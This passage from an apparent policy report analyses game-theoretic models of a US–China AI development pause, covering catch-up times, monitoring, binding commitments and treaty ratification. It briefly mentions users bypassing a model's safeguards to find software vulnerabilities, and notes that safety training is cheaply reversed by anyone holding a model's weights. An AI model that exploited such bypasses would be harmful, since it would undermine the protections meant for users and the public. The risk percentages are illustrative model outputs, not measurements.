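McGuire assumes that catching up takes as long as the lead, so a country eight months ahead could stop for eight months. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model with one leader and one follower to argue that a halted leader would stay ahead for longer than its original lead.

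### Why a follower slows down as it gets closer

The follower does its own research, which continues whatever the leader does, and it also learns from the leader's discoveries. The further behind it is, the more it has to learn, so Gan assumes that learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, the gap narrows and the follower learns less from the leader each month, so near the end it relies almost entirely on its own research.

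Suppose the gap is 30 points, and the follower closes one point a month through its own research and, at first, four through learning from the leader. Before the halt, both countries advanced five points a month, so the follower was six months behind. Because learning slows as the gap narrows, the follower takes about 12 months to catch a halted leader, rather than the six it would take at its original speed. After six months, it has closed only about 21 points, and learning adds little more than one point a month.

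In general, if learning closes a share d of the gap each month, and u is the ratio of learning to own research at the moment of the halt, the catch-up time in months is

ln(1 + u) / d.

In the example d is 4/30 and u is 4, which gives 12 months.

The full version of Gan's model adds growing computing power and AI that speeds up research. It covers AI's progress from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops.

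Those 12 months are an assumption. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then calculated that for both to be true, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress would have to come from learning from the leader. Nobody has measured that share, and it changes with the size of the lead. In the simpler version of the model, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94 per cent if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight. A follower that was six months behind and learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months, which is what the MIRI treaty's drafters expected of the nearest Chinese company.

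A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. In Gan's calibration, it needs to spend only about 0.85 per cent of its computing power on making models more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. The follower then catches up just as the leader finishes. But the lead shrinks throughout, so the leader has less and less time to react if something goes wrong.

Even a leader that had lost its whole lead would keep some leverage. In Gan's model, the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its computing power, so a leader that restarted after the two had drawn level would soon pull ahead again. That figure is close to McGuire's estimate that China would produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms, though Chinese companies also rent and import chips. If the 1.7 per cent figure is roughly right, an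 American government that halted for a year could still credibly threaten to resume, provided that it had kept its researchers and data centres.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

Gan also estimates an 80 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI in either country if both race. The chance falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months. On these estimates, almost all of the benefit of a year's pause comes from the leader's own pause.

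A leader pausing alone has to resume after 12 months or let the follower overtake it. If both pause, neither gains on the other, so they can keep pausing. The estimated risk falls to 7 per cent after a joint pause of 24 months and to 2.3 per cent after 36. In this model, a treaty helps mainly by letting the leader pause for longer.

Gan calls these percentages illustrative. They start from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a leader racing at full speed faces a 75 per cent risk by itself. Gan also assumes that the first country to build AI better than top human experts ends the danger from the other, for example through some defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the risk is 99 per cent if both race, 94 per cent if the leader pauses alone for a year, and 79 per cent after a joint pause of 24 months. A government that doubted it could stop its rival's project would therefore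 gain little safety by pausing alone.

How a government slows its own companies also matters. The table shows Gan's estimates of global risk, in per cent, when the follower races throughout.

| What the leader does | If the first to finish ends the danger | If both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80 | 99 |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29 | 94 |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71 | 96 |
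| Uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41 | 86 |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97 | 99 |
| Does its research with models several months old | 87 | 97 |

The last two rules cut the leader's own risk from 75 per cent to 65 and 68, so they look sensible for a country without rivals. But they slow the leader mostly towards the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up having done less safety research, and two countries have highly dangerous systems instead of one. Under the risk ceiling, the follower accounts for 47 percentage points of the global risk, up from 13 in an open race. A fixed split of computing power works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. It resembles Kokotajlo's proposal to make companies use 80 per cent of their computing power for customers, although in Gan's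 model much of the benefit comes from the quarter set aside for safety.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

A joint pause stops progress in capability, but each country keeps adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed development would therefore advance faster the later it started. In Gan's calibration, computing power doubles every six months. The time a cheating follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the capability gap has not changed.

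To judge how long governments would tolerate this, Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it resumes while its rival stays paused. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes too, and the country that cheated gets 1. Cheating gains a country nothing on average if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5.

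As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to spend more to keep that 32 per cent chance. Neither government will spend more than the 1.5 points it gains from pausing. In the example, the cost reaches that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but at least one government would do better by leaving. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation could never begin. A verified promise by both countries to do equal safety research would extend cooperation to month 25.5. All of these periods are shorter than the five years that Plan A's pause is meant to last.

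*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that both countries can see a breakout's importance once inspectors find it. Secrecy inside companies makes that importance harder to see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, a company can develop capabilities that become visible only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to slow down.

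Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan chose the values of control and survival and the cost of monitoring without evidence. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the same calibration, however, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would still finish behind the leader, which would resume on schedule and overtake it. When Gan replaced the governments' assumed view of the risks with the much higher risks from the simulation, cooperation was possible only between months 6 and 10. At the start, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would not respond to a breakout, and a follower that knew this could cheat without fear of a response.

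### If the two countries are equal

A country that halts with no lead falls behind at once, so in the model only a country that is clearly ahead gains an advantage by halting first.

A joint pause is also harder to start between evenly matched countries. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch a halted leader in 4.4 months. Inspections would have to be about 2.7 times as intensive as in the main example, and neither government would pay for them at Gan's baseline cost. If the two were also equal in capability, a cheater would go ahead on the first day, so an agreement could hold only if a cheater needed a long lead before it could use it decisively. If the cheater needed a six-month lead, no pause could begin, but if it needed 12 months, a pause could last until month 12.4.

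These results weaken the case for waiting until China catches up before negotiating, which some supporters of easing chip controls suggest. Parity might make equal limits more acceptable to Beijing, but each side would have less time to respond to a violation.

### When a government would want to pause

Gan assumes that each government would rather break out than pause if nobody could catch it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Anthony Aguirre, examine when that would be true. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. The result depends on how bad each government thinks losing control would be compared with winning safely, which the model values at 1.

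There are four possible situations. Both states race if they fear losing to the rival more than they fear losing control of the technology. Both pause if they fear losing control enough. If their fears fall in between, each may want to pause only if the other does, which is a problem of trust. Or the leader may pause while the rival races, because the rival sees a chance to overtake and doesn't fear the technology enough to pass up that chance.

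Roussel and colleagues give formulas for the thresholds between these situations. The table applies them to two enemies in a winner-takes-all race, using their main-case settings. Each number is the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win.

| | Both race | Trust problem | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur | above 8.9 |
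| Leader has a 90% chance of winning an even contest | below 1.0 | does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

If equal rivals both thought a loss of control was three times as bad as victory was good, each would pause once it was sure that the other had, so a visible halt by one could lead the other to join. If one rival were far ahead and both had the same fears, the leader would want to pause, but its halt would not persuade the other, which would have little hope of winning without cutting corners. Both would pause at a lower ratio of harm to benefit if losing the race were less disastrous. For equal rivals, the ratio needed for a joint pause drops from 1.6 to 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller.

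The 15 per cent risk is a judgment based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31 per cent. Typical estimates for extinction are nearer 5 per cent. Under the formula for equal rivals, a joint pause is stable at a 15 per cent risk if governments think losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At a 5 per cent risk, they must think it 2.9 times as bad.

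"Pausing" in this model is closer to developing carefully than to a full halt, because a state that pauses can still build superintelligence. If a state pauses while an equal rival races, the rival wins about four times out of five. A dominant leader that pauses alone still wins two times out of three. Unlike Gan's model, this one doesn't include calendar time, so it can't show how a lead shrinks during a pause.

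Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters by researchers, American opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since late 2023, beginning with Britain. Most of this evidence is Western, and the leader's willingness to pause is not enough if the rival must be persuaded. If Kokotajlo is right in guessing that Chinese leaders don't take loss of control very seriously, they would be below the threshold.

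### Whether cheating would pay

A simpler account treats the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt that Babic and Wong describe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the usual reasons for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about survival. They argue that these same reasons make racing irrational. A project with such military potential would invite attack from rivals, could escape control, and would concentrate enough power to threaten democracy at home. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only because it expected the other to.

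They illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than one in nine. They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". They also suggest that a state could promise to hold back if the other does, but doubt that any promise would be strong enough by itself when survival is at stake.

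An example shows why one state might still race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it will go ahead. On these numbers, an American halt makes sense only if it lowers the Chinese risk below 10 per cent, whether by example or by treaty.

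Gan argues that a government would cheat if it knew its rival had stopped, so a treaty needs constant monitoring. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would have no reason to cheat. Gan's assumptions can support either conclusion, depending on the chance of catastrophe after a secret breakout, which Gan puts at 20 per cent. If governments believed it was above 34 per cent, breaking out would be worth less to them than pausing even if nobody noticed, and the game would become a trust dilemma. An American halt could then plausibly lead China to stop too, whereas at 20 per cent it would give China an opening to exploit.

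### The size of the American lead

The best available measurements compare public models, and they vary. In September 2026 the software organisation Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were three to six months behind the frontier. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported both figures and an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months.

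Gan's figure of a six-month lag and McGuire's of eight months both fall within this range. On a widely used index by the firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change to the index, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse. None of these figures covers unreleased models that companies use internally.

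Tom's Hardware attributes the widening gap to tighter rules on renting chips abroad, which reportedly led Zhipu to delay releases, and to American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Both could lengthen catch-up time. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds about three months to the 12-month catch-up time, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds one and a half. But catch-up time would shorten if Chinese companies replaced copying with their own research, because a follower that keeps pace through its own work catches a halted leader sooner than one that depends on copying. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips.

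### What the June 2026 suspension can show

For 18 days in June 2026, two of America's most capable models were unavailable to the public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The order followed reports that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mythos 5 returned to about 100 American organisations on 26 June, and the government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Engadget's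 *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 came back the next day with new filters that blocked the bypass technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Within a day of the restriction, Zhipu, a Chinese rival, announced GLM-5.2, an open model that no government could withdraw. Its share price rose by a third the following Monday. Its founder called the restriction "deeply regrettable", and the company presented it as evidence that customers abroad couldn't rely on American models. Thorbecke's *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* called this a free advertisement and quoted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urging his country to "build out and diversify". If Washington halted by withdrawing models that foreigners already use,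 it could lose customers and the goodwill of allies within days. A halt on training alone would let those customers keep the models they have.

Zhipu could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, however, so its launch shows commercial opportunism more than rapid catch-up. Thorbecke thought the gap between the best American and Chinese models had been widening that year. The order also did not restrict training, and Anthropic's competitors kept selling their models. Gold (2026) quoted Anthropic's warning in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but the government never applied it that widely.

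In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the security researcher Muhammad Amir cites the episode as a sign that a pause can't contain AI, since Anthropic said that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities. That is a good reason not to expect much from an order to one company, but it applies less to a national halt, which would also stop the other American developers.

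The 18-day suspension was too short to test Gan's assumption about learning, because models take months to build. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* (2026) claims that several leading Chinese laboratories had relied heavily on Claude's answers to train their models, and that the order cut them off from its newest generation. If so, their progress should have slowed, but several of China's leading laboratories deny relying on distillation. Chinese developers could also still learn from Anthropic's older models and from every other American company.

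## Tying one's own hands: binding commitments and domestic ratification

When the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's two models in June 2026, it kept the power to lift the order at any time, and lifted it after 18 days. A rival deciding whether to join a halt would want assurance that the halt could not end so easily. A government can offer that assurance by binding itself, which means giving up some of its power to change course. Bargaining theorists have studied this tactic since the 1950s, but mostly for negotiators who bind themselves to refuse concessions, whereas a binding commitment to stop AI development is itself a concession.

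### How weakness can help a negotiator

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so he won't believe a plain refusal to go higher. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,500 would now cost him $21,500. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept it.

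Governments can use their legislatures in the same way. If other countries know that a president is free to settle and would rather concede than see the talks fail, they will hold out for concessions. If the law fixes the president's position, and Congress clearly won't change it in time, they have to accept that position or go without an agreement. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing such tactics throughout the five years he spent in foreign-aid and military negotiations after joining the Marshall Plan.

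In the earlier example of a treaty worth 100 points, the leading country, L, valued racing at 40 and the follower, F, valued it at 20, so an even split of the remaining 40 gave L 60. Suppose L's legislature makes clear it will reject any treaty that gives L less than 70. F can accept 30 or keep racing for 20, so it accepts. But if the legislature insists on 85, F would get only 15 from the treaty, so it refuses. The talks also fail if both legislatures insist on 70. Schelling warned of this risk, which grows when each side commits before hearing what the other has done.

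The tactic's strength depends on how much a negotiator would lose by backing down. Dutta (2023) builds a model of bargaining on that loss in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, negotiators try to commit themselves before talks but may later find they are free to compromise. As both sides' commitments weaken, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash rule, which allows uneven splits. So if everyone expected L's legislature to give way, its demand for 70 would have little effect on the outcome.

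### Why a promise to stop is different

The buyer makes his bet with an outsider because if he made the seller a promise instead, the seller could cancel it. Schelling compares the power to bind oneself to a company's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but nobody would lend money to a company that couldn't be. Likewise, a government that can bind itself not to restart can make deals that a government free to restart cannot.

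A country that binds itself this way gives up its threat to race. Once Anna has rented out her bakery every Sunday for a year, Marek believes she will stay closed, but he also knows she can't punish him for opening. A game in Schelling's essay shows what a country in her position lacks. The version below applies it to AI, with invented numbers that rank the outcomes for each government from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

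| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
| United States races | US 4, China 0 | US 0, China 1 |

In this example, the American government fears losing control of AI so much that it would rather stop alone than race against China. China does better by racing, whatever the United States does. If neither government can commit, China races and the United States stops, which is what Roussel and colleagues found when a leader is far ahead.

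Washington can change this only by committing to match whatever China does. This combines a threat to race if China races, which Washington would rather not carry out, with a promise not to race if China stops, which it would be tempted to break. With only the threat, China would expect the United States to race in any case and would race too. With only the promise, China could race safely and get a payoff of 4. Faced with both, China gets 3 by stopping and 1 by racing, so it stops.

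An unconditional law against frontier AI development commits the United States to restraint but contains no threat to restart if China keeps going. A law that halted development for as long as China did the same, and ordered a restart otherwise, would contain both the promise and the threat. But Beijing might doubt that Congress would tell companies to resume work it had just described as a danger to humanity. If a less frightened American government preferred racing to stopping alone, its threat to race would be believable without any law, and it would need to bind only its promise to stop if China did.

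The timing of a binding commitment also matters. If L gives up its ability to restart before talks begin, it bargains from the weaker position that earned it 45 points in the earlier example. If it instead prepares the same measures in advance and makes them binding on the day F signs, F gets the assurance and L can still hold out for 60. Binding early makes sense mainly when the rival won't negotiate otherwise.

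Schelling suggested that parties who distrust each other split a bargain into small parts. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first may be cheated. If they pay in many small instalments, each risks only one instalment at a time. Two countries could halt AI development a month at a time, each renewing its pause after checking on the other. Like Osgood's small steps, the method works less well if one country could win everything with a single breakout.

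### Four ways to bind a halt

A government could bind itself by law, by physical or technical means, by admitting inspectors, or by staking its reputation. These methods differ in how much they burden the government and how easily it could undo them.

An American law would bind the president more than it would bind Congress, because a later Congress can repeal it. Repeal is public and slow, since Senate rules usually require 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on a bill. A president who opposed the law could act faster by not enforcing it. Vague wording would make this easier, and Schelling noted that negotiators often escape their commitments by reinterpreting them. The word "superintelligence" is already open to reinterpretation. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and asked his science adviser to propose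 a legal definition within 60 days, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. A law based on the number of operations in a training run would leave less room for dispute. Schelling advised tying bargains to something both sides can observe, even if it is not what they care about.

Physical measures are harder to undo. Schelling's example is two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and make sure of it by destroying the island's usefulness. Similarly, a country could dismantle data centres or send its chips abroad. This would be enormously expensive, and replacing them would take months or years, but the country would still have its researchers and their knowledge. Limits built into the chips would be less wasteful, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites an estimate that the most flexible kind could take "several years"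 to develop. Software limits are weaker. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, can cheaply reverse the training.

Inspectors can't stop a country from restarting, and its government can expel them in a day. But the country can't restart secretly, because inspectors would notice and expelling them would warn the rival. Inspection requires a country to give up less than dismantling anything would, although it may expose trade secrets and military work.

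A public pledge is easy to make. Schelling thought that staking one's reputation was sometimes the only way to commit, but this works only if an audience knows both what was pledged and what was done. The six companies' pledges in the White House accord of September are public, but the accord can't force the companies to show that they have kept them. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached on military AI has no published text, so neither could easily show that the other had broken it. Companies can also withdraw a pledge when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

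The ratings below are rough judgments based on these points.

| | Cost of adopting it | How easily the country could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | High, because Congress has to agree | With difficulty if Congress must repeal it, more easily if the president stops enforcing it |
| Dismantled or exported hardware | Very high | Slowly, over months or years |
| Foreign inspectors | Moderate | Quickly, but the rival would notice |
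| Public pledge | Low | Very easily |

Inspection makes a country's promise more believable while leaving its data centres intact, so the country can reassure a rival and still keep some of its threat to restart. How much this helps depends on how much time a warning would give the rival. In Gan's model of a joint pause, that time shrinks as both countries add chips.

### Binding a country that already has powerful AI

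Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider a harder case, in which "restraint" means a limit on how a country uses AI rather than a halt in building it. In their paper, the United States goes on to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks, and it tries to convince other countries that it won't use this AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest worry that a rival without such assurance might start a war to stop the United States from building it.

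Their paper describes a package of measures that the United States could begin soon. The country could hold regular talks with its rivals and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. It could build hardware limits that keep AI from acquiring the most threatening abilities. It could also appoint officials with a record of caution, write strict rules for the government's own use of AI, and open its most secret weapons programmes to closer oversight.

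Patell and Guest would also give Congress more control over decisions to use force, but they warn that such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation lasting more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons might be over sooner or might not involve any soldiers. Presidents can also delay telling most of Congress about covert action, so a law that covered only open warfare would leave a gap.

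They describe three further devices as speculative. The United States could place valuable assets in escrow, and a third party would keep them if the United States broke its word. For example, it could house AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, much as in Plan A. It could build "active shields", weapons that work only in response to an attack. Or it could set up a mechanism to automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

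All of these devices face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that seems severe today may be trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power. That country might no longer care what others thought of it, and it might be able to take its assets back from escrow by force. They also describe a type shift problem, which arises because leaders change. A rival could trust the current president and still fear the next one, or fear what the same president would become with nobody able to resist him.

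In their formal model, a rival first decides whether to attack, without knowing whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. If the rival holds back, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. The rival learns nothing from money the United States spends up front to signal goodwill, because an aggressive government would spend it too in order to avoid a war and dominate later. A penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate works only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. The rival then feels safe even though it still doesn't know which kind of government it faces.

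This weakens one argument for halting first. In the earlier bargaining example, a halt reassured F because a dishonest leader rarely halted. In Patell and Guest's model, a dishonest leader would accept almost any up-front sacrifice. But a halt also delays the advantage that an aggressive government wants, so a rival could still learn something from it, as long as work had not continued in secret.

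Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Americans would want to use it. Suppose the rival would lose 30 points from a preventive war and 100 from American domination, so it attacks if it thinks the risk of domination is above 30 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of abuse, American promises have to halve that chance to prevent an attack. If it instead thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it, the overall risk falls to about 34 per cent, and lowering the chance of abuse from 60 to 50 per cent is enough.

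A rival may also think that an American advantage would be temporary, in which case the promises need to last only until the rival catches up. Any of these doubts would make a halt more reassuring, but a rival that doubted superintelligence was possible would also see less need for a treaty.

### What a government can get approved at home

The discussion so far has treated each country as a single bargainer, but a government also has to satisfy people at home who can block a deal. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other at one level and with their own legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would win approval at home. A treaty is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

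Putnam found the same trade-off as Schelling. A government with a small win-set can demand better terms because it can truthfully say that its legislature would reject anything else, but it is also more likely to get no deal. If legislators in the treaty example valued the outcomes as their governments did, they would approve any treaty that gave L between 40 and 80 points.

The size of a win-set depends on what people expect to happen without a deal, because legislators can only choose between the proposed treaty and no treaty. If L has halted while F races, no treaty is worth 25 points to L and 35 to F, so treaties that give L between 25 and 65 points could pass. L's legislature would accept worse terms than before the halt, and F knows it. If the halt has also made both countries safer, so that no treaty is worth 32 to L and 42 to F, the range shrinks to between 32 and 58. Legislators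 who think the danger has passed feel less urgency about ratifying anything.

Companies may move in the opposite direction. While they are free to develop AI, a treaty would stop them from building their next models. Once a domestic law has already stopped them, a treaty would restrict them little further and would stop their foreign competitors too. Supporters of moving first usually cite the American chemical company DuPont's change of side on ozone, which a later section describes. The officials who enforce the halt could also come to support a treaty, since they would have the staff and expertise to run it and would not want foreign developers to undermine their work.

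This works only if the companies expect the halt to last. If they think they can get it repealed, they will spend their money on that, because repeal would serve them better than a treaty. Investors and data centre workers would probably join them. A halt that looks permanent therefore gives companies more reason to want a treaty, but it weakens the government's threat to restart.

A domestic halt could also remove a rival's doubt about whether the government can deliver. Putnam distinguishes a government that deliberately breaks its word from one that can't get its promise approved at home, and he calls the second case involuntary defection. In trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised their duty, but Congress refused. If Congress had already passed a halt, China would know the most difficult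 vote was over.

Putnam's main case, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, shows how foreign and domestic pressure can combine. West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and President Jimmy Carter agreed to end controls on oil prices. In each country, a powerful minority already wanted the policy but couldn't win until foreign demands strengthened its position. One Japanese finance official described the cause as "Seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics." An American halt might similarly help Chinese officials who already wanted limits on AI, and a Chinese offer might help American campaigners. This kind of pressure works only if such a group already exists in the other country.

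The Germans and Japanese also acted first, enacting their parts of the deal more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices and nearly two years before the change was complete. Carter could have broken his word but kept it, because breaking it would have hurt him both at home and abroad. This is evidence that a country can safely go first after an agreement, but not that others will follow a country that moves before one exists.

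### Ratification in the United States

The Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so 34 of its 100 members can block one. American negotiators have used this to their advantage. During talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. But Putnam thought the rule also made other countries warier of dealing with the United States.

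The two-thirds rule matters most when senators disagree about the terms. Suppose that 45 per cent would vote only for an AI treaty that kept the chip controls, 45 per cent only for one that lifted them, and 10 per cent for either. Either treaty would win 55 per cent, enough for a simple majority. Putnam uses a similar example to show that a divided country can be easier to bargain with than a united one, but here the two-thirds rule would block both treaties.

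A president can also submit an agreement as an ordinary bill, as presidents usually do for trade deals. The bill needs a majority in each house. After the American Selling Price episode, Congress passed a law in 1974 that guaranteed trade deals a straight vote for or against, and it could do the same for AI agreements. An agreement that passed this way could be easier for a later Congress to abandon, since most of it would rest on an ordinary law.

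Neither route is open without the president, and Trump opposes slowing down. At the start of October 2026, days after his summit with Xi, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he refused to cooperate even on safety. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that after meeting Xi again in November he was open to "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". In the same week, Bessent also argued against a halt, saying that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best American defence was for the country's laboratories to stay at the frontier.

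Congress could impose a halt on an unwilling president only by overriding his veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. A treaty needs approval only from the Senate. While Trump is in office, a unilateral halt would therefore be harder to get through Congress than a treaty he wanted. Ansari's call for a pause faces this obstacle, and as a House member she would have no vote on a treaty.

Trump's public statements are a form of commitment. By telling Americans that "whoever wins SI wins", he makes any later limit look like a defeat. Schelling saw that negotiators often stir up public opinion so that they can't concede, and that they later need an excuse to settle. The phrase "moderate regulations" could provide one, since Trump could accept quite strict rules under that name and still deny that he had slowed anything down.

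A hawkish president might also find it easier to get an agreement ratified. People often say that only a staunch anti-communist like Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China, because nobody would suspect him of being soft. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) finds some support for this idea in arms control treaties, but argues that dovish presidents can get round their disadvantage by making deals with other political leaders. An American president who halted first would probably look like a dove by the time a treaty reached the Senate, and might have to offer senators concessions, such as military spending, for their votes.

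State laws can go ahead without the president. The Illinois law on independent audits will create auditors, state officials and company staff whose work depends on checking AI. This is a smaller version of the domestic support a halt might create. But states can't make treaties, and an audit requirement doesn't stop anyone from training a larger model. The companies that have to comply might support a federal law to replace the state rules, and could press for it to be weaker.

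The opinion polls that Roussel and colleagues cite give campaigners some encouragement, but they are weak evidence about ratification. Polls count everyone equally, whereas Putnam expected the people with the most at stake to have the most influence. For AI, those people are the developers and their investors. Respondents may also favour a halt in general but oppose one that China has not joined.

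Industry is not united, however. VOA reported that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people would struggle to control superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Ansari reposted it with her demand for a ban. In the passages VOA quoted, Wang asked researchers to leave the "default path" but did not ask Congress to stop them.

### How far China can be described in the same way

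Putnam's theory also covers countries that are not democracies. He treated any group whose opposition could defeat an agreement as part of ratification, and his examples include the Japanese armed forces, which had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In China, a committee of the legislature formally ratifies important treaties. But few outsiders expect it to refuse what the Communist Party's leaders have agreed, so the real bargaining happens out of public view.

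The armed forces are one likely participant. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its opponents. Others are chipmakers and AI companies, which have an interest in the state's drive for self-sufficiency that a halt would undercut. The scientists who test Chinese models for extreme risks are on the other side. Nobody outside the leadership can say which deals these groups would block, so an estimate of China's win-set would be a guess.

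Schelling noted that democratic and totalitarian governments differ in their ability to tie themselves through public opinion. A Chinese negotiator can't convincingly claim that voters would reject a deal, and China's legislature is less likely than America's to refuse to ratify one. But Beijing could reverse an AI halt quickly, with no public debate to warn other countries. China could therefore infer more from an American law than the United States could from a Chinese one. If Washington passed a halt and asked Beijing to match it, it would need an assurance other than legislation, such as inspectors in Chinese data centres.

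## How rivals interpret a leader's restraint

If Congress passed a halt, Chinese leaders could read the law and perhaps confirm that American companies were obeying it. But their response would depend on why they thought Washington had stopped. They might conclude that the United States was weak, that it wanted a joint halt, or that it wanted to lock in its lead. Much of the disagreement about halting first is about which explanation Beijing would believe.

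### Weakness, goodwill or lock-in

If Chinese leaders saw a US halt as weakness, they would think that something had forced it, such as angry voters, a stock market crash or models that US companies could no longer manage. They would expect the halt to continue whatever they did, so they would carry on with their own AI development, wait for further concessions and ask for more in any talks. They would have little reason to complain in public, because the halt would be helping them.

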